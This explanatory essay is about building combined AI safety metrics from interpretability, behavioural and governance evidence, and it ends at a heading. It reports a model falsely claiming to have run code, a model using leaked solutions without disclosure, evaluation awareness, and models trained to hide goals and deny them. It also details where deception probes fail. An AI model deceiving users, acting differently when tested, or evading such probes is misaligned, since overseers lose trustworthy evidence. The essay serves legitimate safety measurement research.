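# Combining interpretability, behavioural evaluation and governance evidence into one AI safety metric

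## Three kinds of safety evidence and the idea of one number

A combined AI safety metric is a single score, grade, probability or verbal level that summarises several kinds of evidence about how safe an AI system is. Interpretability evidence comes from inspecting or altering a model's internal computations. A behavioural evaluation is a test that records what a model does under set conditions. Governance evidence covers the laws, company policies and actual practices under which people build and use a model.

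Different specialists produce these three kinds of evidence with different tools, and there is no agreed way to combine them. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and found no multidimensional protocol that anyone applies consistently across the leading models. Several organisations still publish combined ratings.

### What each kind of evidence is about

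In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), a document of test results for its new language model, which it offers in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The document contains a small, clear case of interpretability evidence. In a coding session where the model could not run code, it rewrote the computer opponent of a browser game, offered two candidate strategies, and reported that the second version won decisively in its runs, although there had been no runs. Anthropic's researchers applied a natural language autoencoder, a tool that produces an English description of a model's activations (the numbers a network computes on its way to each word). For the words reporting the runs, the description was that the model "never actually ran it in the session".

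The transcript alone shows that the claim was false, because the session had no code tools. The readout adds some evidence that the model internally represented the claim as false, which would make it a fabrication rather than a slip. But the finding covers only the internals of an early snapshot of one model, and the researchers were looking at transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Anthropic did not take this case or others like it as a sign of significant misalignment.

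The same document includes a behavioural finding on a related kind of dishonesty. Anthropic gave the model coding tasks whose solutions had leaked into the working environment, for instance through a newer release of the software that already contained the fix, and tested whether it would tell the user where its answer came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. This result describes the final snapshot's outputs on these tasks, under this way of grading. The interpretability and behavioural findings therefore describe different versions of the model, even though they appear in one document about one product.

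*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a model as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, with parameters θ, the numbers set by training. Behavioural study collects pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)) for inputs *x* in a finite test set and treats the model as a black box. Mechanistic study examines the parameters and the activations they produce to work out how the model computes its output. A deployed model meets inputs outside the finite test set that no tester thought of, and the test results give only indirect evidence of how it will behave on them.

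That notation has no place for governance evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies, partly on whether they have a public whistleblowing policy with rules for employees who want to report a danger. As of June 2026, it found such a policy only at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mistral stated that it had a formal policy but had not published it, and Meta's code of conduct referred to one that the public could not retrieve. These findings describe the companies' conduct and would still hold if the companies replaced their models.

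Governance evidence can also cover governments. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) scores countries on their frameworks, government initiatives, civil society activity and enabling conditions. It records whether such measures exist and what they are like, but does not directly assess whether they work.

Ulurmak and Kurban call governance "an assurance layer, not a behavioral safety score" because versioned records and outside access make safety claims easier to inspect but do not themselves make a model behave safely. They also point out that the research literatures do not share a unit of evidence, even where their terms overlap. Researchers who study attacks on models count attacks, under a stated number of attempts and a stated judge. Those who study model internals work with checkpoints, layers and interventions, while governance researchers study disclosures and institutional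 processes.

### Why people want one number

A hospital deciding whether to install a diagnostic system must choose yes or no, however many reports it has read. Most buyers are in this position. They cannot rerun the tests, and three kinds of evidence that point in different directions do not help them decide.

Regulators have a similar problem. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* that the law does not specify which technical evaluations count as meaningful evidence. Deciding when to act makes the problem harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may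 entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A number with a threshold seems to offer a solution because it would settle in advance how much evidence is enough.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, argue that each company or country sees too few systems and accidents to spot every new danger by itself, so safety evidence has to be comparable and reusable beyond the system that produced it. This argument supports shared formats, but it does not require a single score, because the three kinds of evidence could still be presented side by side.

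The public learns about safety claims through company reports, news stories and leaderboards. Emmerson and colleagues built their Systemic Risk Index for these readers. This dashboard uses 19 public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to rate models, and shows each rating as both a score and a grade. The researchers asked 21 people to explore it and then fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The sample is small and the understanding self-reported, but the gap is worrying because a single number is easiest to misuse when its limits are unclear.

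The number can take several forms:

- **A score or a grade.** Anthropic's overall result from the Future of Life Institute is 2.66 on a scale that runs from 0 to 4.3, which translates into a C+. On the dashboard of Emmerson and colleagues the same company has 73.5 and a B+.
- **A probability.** *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) proposes the calibrated confidence that a particular decision, such as deploying a model, is warranted given the available evidence. Calibrated means that of the decisions rated at 90%, about nine in ten turn out to be warranted. The decision-maker compares the figure with a threshold, which is higher where human safety is at stake.
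- **A verbal level.** Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models as "low rather than very low".

These forms carry different information. *The AI Evaluability Gap* attaches its probability to a decision, and notes that two systems with indistinguishable outcomes can call for different decisions because the evidence behind those outcomes is better for one system. A plain performance score would miss this difference. The verbal risk level also depends on uncertainty. Anthropic found in its automated audit that Mythos 5.1 behaved somewhat better overall than Mythos 5, but it raised the risk level, citing increased uncertainty after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. A reader who took the level for a plain description of the model's behaviour would wrongly conclude that the behaviour had got worse.

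### The basic terms of measurement

The vocabulary for judging such numbers comes largely from older fields, such as educational testing, that also try to measure properties nobody can observe directly. A construct is the property a measurement is supposed to capture, such as mathematical ability or the safety of a model. An indicator is an observable quantity that serves as a sign or component of the construct, such as an exam mark or the number of harmful actions in a test. A composite index is a number calculated from several indicators by a stated rule, such as averaging.

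Two indices can cover the same companies and use the same letter grades but measure different constructs. The dashboard of Emmerson and colleagues draws only on benchmarks of model behaviour, while the Future of Life Institute's index includes some benchmark results but mostly covers what companies do and disclose. The overview published by Emmerson's team ranks xAI third of nine companies and Meta seventh. The institute ranks Meta fourth and xAI seventh among the same nine. Timing or the choice of models may explain some of the difference, but the rankings can differ without either index being wrong. A reader who knows only that both are "safety ratings" can't tell why they differ.

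Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when incidental conditions, such as the grader, change. Emmerson and colleagues checked some aspects of both. They use language models to grade many of the answers, so they checked reliability by comparing those grades with human ones. Agreement ranged from 0.78 to 0.82 on a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when graders always agree, which is about as high as the agreement between two humans. They also reword the benchmark questions, because models may have memorised the published versions. In a blind audit, a human rater judged that 83% of the sampled rewrites still tested the original harm. The audit matters for validity because a safe answer to a question that no longer asks for anything harmful is not evidence of safety.

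*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) traced disagreement between harm benchmarks to measurement choices of this sort. It recommends publishing the full scoring configuration with each score, including the judge model and version, the rubric, the threshold and the aggregation rule. It also recommends limiting safety claims to constructs with evidence of validity. This standard is demanding for a metric that spans all three kinds of evidence, because evidence that a benchmark measures refusal of harmful requests does not support the claim that an average of benchmarks, probes and policies measures "safety".

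### Where interpretability goes missing

Published indices mix behavioural and governance evidence fairly freely, but they contain hardly any interpretability evidence in the sense of findings about a particular model, as in the fabricated test run above.

Of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's published list, four are results on behavioural benchmarks. Many others concern governance in the broad sense, including safety frameworks, whistleblowing, incident reporting and positions on regulation. Interpretability appears by name only once, in the description of "Technical AI Safety Research", an indicator that tracks whether companies publish work relevant to extreme risks. Its data are publication counts: 46 for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, 9 for Meta, 4 for Alibaba Cloud, and none for the other four companies. These counts combine interpretability papers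 with work on human oversight, on making models unlearn things, and on testing for dangerous capabilities.

A count like this is probably quite reliable, since two people using the same inclusion rules would reach nearly the same total. But it has poor validity as an indicator of whether a given model is safe, because a company could publish 46 excellent papers and then release a model whose internals nobody had looked at. The count is better classed as governance evidence. It is useful for describing how a company spends its researchers' time and how much it shares, but it doesn't describe what the researchers found.

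Other combined assessments also lack interpretability evidence. Ulurmak and Kurban treat interpretability as one of the eight bodies of literature in their survey, but none of the seven indicators in their illustrative audit of ten models comes from a model's internals. The indicators cover capability, resistance to attack on one attempt and on a hundred, flattery of the user, privacy, transparency and openness to audit. Ulurmak and Kurban want researchers to validate mechanistic indicators before anyone treats them as safety metrics, and they would also keep behaviour and governance in separate columns.

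The omission has ordinary explanations. Entries in an index must be comparable across companies, and the Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information, which the companies control. Outsiders can inspect the internals of a model whose parameters are public, but when customers can reach a model only through the company's interface, outsiders generally depend on the developer to look inside and publish what it finds.

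The omission still matters, partly because it makes the behavioural evidence harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which makes testing before release less trustworthy. This is called evaluation awareness, and a model can have it without saying so. In one simulated conversation in the Anthropic document, the early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 supported an emotionally dependent user well over many months of story time, declining to run the user's life and pointing them back to friends and a therapist. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned graders, but the readouts suggested that the model represented the exchange as a graded exercise. A behavioural score would record the good conduct but not this sign of evaluation awareness, which might change how far to trust that conduct.

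### An invented example: developers A and B

This example uses two invented developers and invented figures. Each developer has one model, for which an assessor has collected three results. The behavioural result comes from 300 trials in which the model had a chance to take a harmful action. The interpretability result comes from a deception probe. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, in this case deception, from a model's internal activations. The governance result comes from a list of ten practices, each of which the assessor marks as met, absent or unknown.

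| Invented data | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions in 300 trials | 0 | 6 |
| Deception probe | alarm | silent |
| Ten governance practices | 9 met, 1 absent | 5 met, 1 absent, 4 unknown |

A has a cleaner test record and a better governance record than B, but only A set off the probe. A may be harmless and the probe too sensitive, or A may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved accordingly, which would explain both the clean record and the alarm. The table doesn't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right. An index built only from behavioural and governance indicators would rank A above B by the same margin whether or not the probe had raised an alarm.

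## Deciding what the number is meant to measure

Whether developer A is safer than developer B depends on what "safer" means. Before collecting any data, whoever builds the metric has to define the term by choosing which harm to measure, what to assess (a model, a deployed system, a company or a country) and which decision the metric will inform.

### Harm, object and decision

The choice of harm matters because protecting against one harm can weaken protection against another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes recent studies in which training aimed at one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. An average over all of these qualities could stay level while a model got much worse at the one a particular user cares about. Some harms are also more serious than others, but a test without severity levels counts an insult and a usable weapon recipe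 as one failure each. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found only 36 that distinguish levels of severity.

Even specialists can leave it unclear what is being assessed. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) to show that its model was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals of its own. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers report that they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the memory, tools and guardrails around it. The distinction matters because, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), prompts, tools and users' working habits shape a model's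 behaviour so strongly that changing them can materially change the risk.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists several groups that might use a rating of AI companies. These include regulators checking whether a company meets its legal duties, investors assessing their exposure, and businesses assessing the liability they take on by building on a model. Inside an organisation, *The AI Evaluability Gap* separates the decision to let a system operate from the decision to keep paying for it. A system can be safe enough to run but not worth the money, so a score that combines safety with value for money is hard to act on.

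The number can measure something very specific. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, rejects the search for a model-wide safety score and evaluates particular claims. One example is that a model's forecasts of pedestrians' positions are calibrated over three seconds on urban routes held out from training. A tester can check that claim, but it covers only the forecasts. A car could forecast well and still brake too late, so the survey asks for separate evidence about planning, behaviour and day-to-day operation.

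The invented developers A and B show how much these choices matter. Suppose a regulator has one inspector to send and wants to find the company that manages its risks worse. The object being measured is the company, and the governance row of the table counts most. A meets nine of the ten practices. B meets five and four are unknown, so B could at best match A, and the inspector should visit B.

Suppose a bank wants a model to move money without supervision, and mainly fears that the model will behave well only while someone is watching. The object is the model connected to the bank's payment system, and the harm is deliberate deception. The regulator's ranking is of almost no use here. A's nine practices hardly help, and its clean test record is only weakly reassuring, since evaluation awareness could explain it. The probe's alarm bears most directly on the bank's fear, and the bank should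 hold A back until someone explains the alarm. The bank would also need to know whether B's six harmful actions were deceit or blunders before clearing B.

### From "safety" to a score in four levels

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a four-level framework from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure contested ideas such as democracy and ideology. Safety can be used to illustrate the four levels.

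The top level is the background concept, which covers everything people mean by a word such as "safety". Safety in this sense is too broad to measure all at once, because it includes refusing to explain how to make a bomb, staying under human control, treating groups fairly and perhaps being made by a careful company.

The next level is the systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the idea to things people can observe. One candidate is the rate at which an AI office assistant with access to files and email takes damaging actions that its user did not authorise. The definition also has to specify the indicators, such as deleted files and leaked messages, and how they combine.

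The third level is the measurement instruments used to get values for the indicators: simulated office tasks, guidelines on what counts as damage, the people or models who do the grading, and the procedure for adding up the results. Applying them to a sample of the assistant's work produces the fourth level, the measurements, such as 6 harmful actions in 300 trials. If every task in the sample was in English, the result may not hold for an office that works in Hindi.

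Wallach and colleagues separate the second and third levels so that people can argue about the definition without having to read code. Their example is a measure of text that demeans social groups. A disabled person might object that the list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". This is a fault in the definition, so better code would not fix it. An auditor might also find a fault in the instrument, such as a bug that drops one pattern from the total.

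Machine-learning researchers have been criticised for often going straight from a background concept to a measurement instrument without first defining the concept precisely. Two benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers only a high-level definition, so each worker had to decide whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. A safety benchmark that asks graders to mark "harmful" actions without further guidance has the same defect. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes writing the precise definition as a structured specification, with a worksheet for checking it, before anyone builds a test.

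The next step, interrogation, is to check whether the measurements are valid. Some checks examine the measure itself, for instance whether its indicators cover the definition. Others examine whether the score predicts anything beyond the test and what happens once people start using it. Wallach and colleagues insist on repeating these checks whenever the context changes. Evidence that the office score is valid for clerical work would not justify using it in a hospital.

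### Two kinds of construct

Systematizing a concept also requires deciding whether the construct causes the indicators or the indicators define the construct, because this determines which statistics make sense.

Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant (2025), in *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*, illustrate the difference with two health questionnaires. The PHQ-9 asks nine questions about depression, on the assumption that a patient's depression causes the answers to all nine. Measurement theorists call this a reflective construct. Health-related quality of life is a formative construct, made up of the five things the EQ-5D asks about: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Someone in severe pain may walk perfectly well, so divergent answers don't mean the questionnaire is faulty.

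In the notation that Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, uses, a reflective model has the form

*yᵢ* = *λᵢη* + *εᵢ*

where *η* is the hidden property, *yᵢ* is an indicator, *λᵢ* is how strongly the property drives that indicator, and *εᵢ* is error. If the errors are unrelated and all the variables have a variance of 1, the correlation between two indicators is *λ*₁*λ*₂. Indicators with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore correlate at 0.56. If they turn out not to correlate at all, the theory is in trouble. A formative model reverses the direction:

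*η* = *γ*₁*x*₁ + *γ*₂*x*₂ + … + *ζ*

Here the indicators *xᵢ* produce the construct, each with its own coefficient *γᵢ*, and *ζ* represents causes that the indicators don't cover. The equation implies nothing about how the indicators correlate. A plain composite index drops *ζ*, so the construct is defined as the weighted sum itself.

| | Reflective | Formative or composite |
|---|---|---|
| Should the indicators correlate? | Yes | Not necessarily |
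| Suitable tests | Consistency among indicators; fit of the model to their correlations; agreement with measures of the same thing and divergence from measures of other things | Coverage of the definition; relevance and overlap of indicators; relation to outside outcomes; effect of changing the indicators or weights |
| Effect of dropping an indicator | Less precision | A different construct |

Measures of a reflective construct should agree with each other more than they agree with measures of other things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If MATH scores correlate as strongly with history trivia scores as with FrontierMath scores, the two mathematics benchmarks may be measuring general skill at benchmarks. Likewise, a lying test and a deception probe should agree with each other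 more than either agrees with an arithmetic test.

Using the wrong tests can change what an index measures. Kruasom describes researchers who start with a broad formative construct, delete the indicators that correlate weakly with the rest, and then report a reliable scale under the original name. The same could easily happen to a safety index. If whistleblowing policies don't correlate with resistance to attack, a statistician might drop them, and the "safety index" would then measure resistance to attack. The data can't show which kind of construct is right either, since models with different causal assumptions can fit the same correlations equally well.

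Formative constructs have critics. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* describes them as "measurement by fiat", because an authority decides which criteria make up the construct, as in professional accreditation. Kruasom reports a dispute over whether this is measurement in the ordinary sense, and suggests that researchers should call the result a composite or an index when the weighted list doesn't reflect an underlying property. That seems right for AI safety, where it is often reasonable for an authority to choose the criteria, but readers should be able to see that the criteria were chosen this way.

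Interpretability and behavioural findings could both reflect one hidden property, such as a tendency to deceive. If so, A's split result needs explaining, because a single tendency should push the probe and the tests in the same direction. Governance evidence can't reflect that same property, since a model's tendency to deceive does not cause its developer to publish a whistleblowing policy. A number that covers all three kinds of evidence must therefore be formative or composite at the top level, though it can have reflective groups underneath. *From Vision to Validation* (2025), an index of AI adoption in the Gulf states, mixes reflective and formative constructs in this way, with technical infrastructure as a reflective construct and governance as a formative one.

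### Whether a model is the right thing to score

A more basic objection is that a model by itself has no safety to measure. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, such as a message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the linked web page or attachment, which isn't shown to the model writing the email. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as sexual abuse images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and they think the argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that some safety measures do belong at the model level and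 that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position by studying industrial disasters. Accidents can happen even when every component works to specification, because the danger lies in how parts and people interact. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem for its 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker. The version in the new aircraft had key differences that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. The paper treats good benchmark results as necessary but not sufficient for safety. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls assessing a system in its context of use "downstream" and assessing a general model apart from any application "upstream". The bank's question about its payment system is downstream, but probe results and benchmark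 scores are usually upstream evidence.

Ulurmak and Kurban raise the objection against governance evidence in particular, which they class as a layer of assurance and not a score for behaviour. In their audit of ten models, Gemini 3 averages 0.695 on the four behavioural indicators and Mistral Large 3 averages 0.655, a gap of 0.04. Adding transparency and openness to audit, where Gemini scores far higher, widens the gap to 0.14, so most of the apparent difference in safety is a difference in disclosure. Several of these scores are estimates, which makes them a poor guide to the two models, but the same effect can arise whenever an average mixes governance and behavioural scores.

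*The AI Evaluability Gap* attacks from the other side, with an argument that behaviour alone can't settle a decision. Two hospitals use the same diagnostic model, and each finds it 94% accurate on its own patients. One hospital introduced it through a randomised rollout, logs every case where a clinician overrides it, watches for drift and keeps records that an outsider can check. The other let clinicians use it where they found it helpful and has only the accuracy figure. The paper's confidence rule, for a decision *D*, evidence *E* and a threshold *τ* fixed beforehand, is

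Conf(*D* | *E*) > *τ*(*D*)

The two hospitals have the same outcomes but different *E*, so only the first can defend deployment. The paper calls this governance non-identifiability, meaning that nobody can work out the right decision from outcomes alone.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the second hospital's patients are in more danger. They may be just as safe, even if nobody can know it. A performance score and a score for confidence in a decision measure different things, and B's four unknown practices fit more naturally in the confidence score. They are a good reason to be less confident in relying on B, but they aren't evidence that it behaves badly.

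The objection about governance does not apply to an index that is labelled as a measure of how well a company manages risk. The Future of Life Institute describes its index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and deploy advanced systems. Stelling and colleagues measured something narrower. They scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks, meaning their policies for handling catastrophic risks, against 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. Anthropic's score means that its documents earned about a third of the marks available under standards adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not that its models are 34% safe.

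Kroll and colleagues' work strengthens this reply. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded, some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the seal that failed, but the organisation did not act. If the score measures a deployed system together with the people who run it, governance does more than provide assurance, because it is part of what makes the system safe or unsafe. Ulurmak and Kurban's objection is right about a score for a model but much weaker against a score for a company.

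A correctly labelled measurement can still be poor. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and warn that written commitments may not match practice. The Future of Life Institute has trouble telling a company that discloses little from one that does little. Kroll and colleagues say that organisations can carry out risk management as a ritual that has no effect on the risk.

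### Weak models that behave badly

It is unclear whether a small model is safe if it constantly tries to deceive its users but is too inept to fool anyone. Yu and colleagues illustrate the puzzle by comparing GPT-5 with the much older GPT-2. GPT-5 is better at nearly everything, but a safety assessor might judge it less safe because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

Safety engineers usually define risk as severity times likelihood, so a weak model can count as safer because it can do less damage. Suppose a weak model misbehaves in one task out of five and does $1 of damage each time, which costs 20 cents per task on average. A strong model that misbehaves in one task out of a thousand and does $1,000 of damage each time costs $1 per task. The strong model misbehaves 200 times less often but is five times as risky. Some published indices include capability in their formulas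 for this reason.

If the construct is the model's disposition, the inept deceiver gets the opposite verdict. Stelling and colleagues note that safety cases for advanced AI typically argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, that controls would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. The inept deceiver meets the first condition but not the third. Someone deciding whether to let it sort holiday photos can reasonably call it safe, but anyone considering training a larger model by the same method should be alarmed, because the larger model may also try to deceive and be better at it.

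*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* observes that an existing model can also gain capabilities through further training or through the software that people build around it. If a model scores well because it is too weak to cause harm, the score should therefore come with a list of the tools the model had during testing, and it should expire when someone connects the model to better ones.

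## Turning interpretability findings into evidence with error rates

To decide how much weight to give the alarm from developer A's probe, the bank in the invented example needs to know how often the probe goes off for deceptive models and how often for honest ones. Without those two rates, the bank can treat the alarm only as a reason to investigate.

### From activations to an alarm

A language model has a separate list of activations for every token (a word or part of a word) at each of its layers. To build a deception probe, researchers collect examples in which they know whether the model is lying, run them through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which compares several such classifiers, uses logistic regression as a baseline:

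*P*(deceptive | *h*) = *σ*(*w*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A simpler version, the mass-mean probe, subtracts the average honest activation from the average deceptive one and uses the difference as *w*.

A probe outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes how this works for the probes introduced in 2025 by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. The training examples combine an instruction to be honest or to deceive with the beginning of a short factual statement, and the probe learns from the activations at the last five tokens. The score for a new answer is the average over all its tokens. The threshold is the score that only 1% of answers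 to ordinary requests exceed.

### Steering and sparse autoencoders

Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, take pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a dishonest reply, and subtract the activations of one from those of the other. The difference is a steering vector, *v*. While the model answers a question, they add the vector to its activations at one layer:

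*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* suppresses the property. Researchers then compare the model's answers with and without the change. A difference can show that a representation affects what the model does, whereas a probe shows only a correlation. But steering can also produce the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to misalignment they did not have.

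For probes and steering, researchers must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder can turn up things nobody thought of. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

The directions *dᵢ* are the features. Training penalises the network for using many of them at once, so most of the strengths *fᵢ* are zero for any given token. A person or a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a label, such as "legal language". Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind check labels by asking a language model to predict from the label how active the feature will be on other texts. A label that passes this check is still only a candidate explanation, because a feature that is active on texts about lying may not be active when the model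 lies.

### What A's alarm is worth

Turning such a result into evidence starts with a precise hypothesis about the model. "A's model is unsafe" is much too broad, and even "A's model is deceptive" may be. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of instructions for producing the training examples explained 70.6% of the variance in deception probes' performance. Picking the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, improved performance more than three times as much as using the best universal probe. A workable hypothesis for the bank is that A's model lies about what it has done with customers' money.

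The next step is to measure error rates on models that researchers know to have or lack the property. They train some models to have it, usually called "model organisms", and keep comparable models without it. The hit rate is the share of model organisms that the probe flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of models without the property that it flags. The assessor then has to argue that these rates apply to the model under assessment, and should report the finding with both the rates and the argument.

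Suppose, still in the invented example, that the probe goes off for 80% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, is then

alarm: 0.80 / 0.05 = 16

silence: 0.20 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21

A's alarm is 16 times as probable if A's model is deceptive as it would be if the model were honest. B's silence is about a fifth as probable if B's model is deceptive as it would be if the model were honest. How likely each model is to be deceptive also depends on how common deception was to begin with, so these results don't make A's model 16 times as likely to be deceptive as B's, or 80% likely to be deceptive. The alarm is stronger evidence than the silence, because it favours deception by a factor of 16 while the silence favours honesty by a factor of less than 5.

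These rates have to be for whole models. If 5% were the false-alarm rate for single answers, an honest model would set off the probe about 15 times in A's 300 trials, so one alarm would not be evidence of dishonesty. Measuring rates for whole models requires many altered and clean models, because each model counts as a single case, however many answers it gives.

### What became of Apollo's deception probes

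Apollo's researchers reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and found that the published code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies an answer by its average token score. When they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

A more serious problem appeared when Cooney and colleagues tested a different kind of lie. Earlier tests mostly used models instructed to lie, but the team trained 13 models to have a secret, such as fabricating academic citations, and to deny it when asked. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies the probe catches and the share of honest answers it correctly passes, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained ones, where guessing would give 0.50. The probe's scores still carried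 some information, with an AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer) of 0.75. This suggests that part of the failure lay in the threshold, which was set using ordinary chat and did not suit these conversations.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) partly reversed this result four months later. The researchers trained larger probes, which read several layers and many tokens at once, on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on seven of the models from Cooney's team and one of their own. AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight models. The test was somewhat favourable because it included only lies that were also visible in the model's written reasoning. A method that needs less compute did about as well. It asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities the model gave to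 "yes" and "no". Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for one of the main probes.

The probe's good error rate on the eighth model did not carry over from one group of users to another. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but it behaved normally with users of the free version. The probe caught 94% of the model's lies to business customers when it denied the goal, with 2% false alarms, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, which is no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may not "believe" that it has the goal, in which case the denial isn't a lie.

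| Probe and setting | Hits | False alarms | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 5% | 16 | 0.21 |
| Apollo's probe, as reported | at least 96% | 1% | at least 96 | at most 0.04 |
| Apollo's probe, corrected | 73.2% | 1% | 73 | 0.27 |
| Bird Labs model, business customers | 94% | 2% | 47 | 0.06 |
| Bird Labs model, free users | 2% | 2% | 1 | 1 |

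The published rates in the table are for single answers, so an assessor could not use them to judge a whole model. The last two rows also come from one model and one kind of probe. If an auditor happened to test the free version and the probe flagged nothing, that result would have no value as evidence, and the auditor could not tell this from the probe's record with business customers.

### Planted lies and natural ones

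Nobody has a set of capable models that became deceptive by accident and whose deception researchers have confirmed, so they estimate error rates using models with deliberately planted properties. Planted properties may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a natural fault might be more diffuse.

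Training a model to say something false may also fail to produce a lie. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. It may instead have learned the answer as a reflex, or come to represent the sky as green. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of altered models from earlier research and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One had learned to assume that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's sex. In tasks where the user's sex mattered only indirectly, such as choosing verb endings in a French translation, it still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. If a probe detects no lie in such a model, it is hard to say whether the probe missed one or there was none.

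Checking the belief first is circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can then include only lies that some method can already detect. Cooney's team selected models whose written reasoning revealed the secret. A language model that read this reasoning scored 0.82 in balanced accuracy, far ahead of the probes, and the team attributes part of that lead to the selection.

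The measured hit rate can therefore be too high or too low, and this error affects silences much more than alarms. If A's probe caught only 40% of naturally deceptive models, with false alarms still at 5%, the likelihood ratio of an alarm would halve to 8, which is still substantial. The ratio for silence would rise from 0.21 to 0.63, so B's silence would be very weak evidence. The false-alarm rate is easier to trust because assessors can measure it on ordinary models, although they have to assume that those models are honest.

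Cooney and colleagues sketch the argument needed to carry rates over. Its conclusion might be that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. The argument starts from the detector's measured miss rate. It requires that the altered models were really lying, that they were under at least as much pressure to hide it as a model in real training, and that the model being assessed did not make its lies easier to catch while researchers were testing the detector. Cooney and colleagues don't expect anyone to make this argument with high confidence at present, but they think lie detectors could plausibly help as one auditing tool among several.

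### Searching for a planted goal

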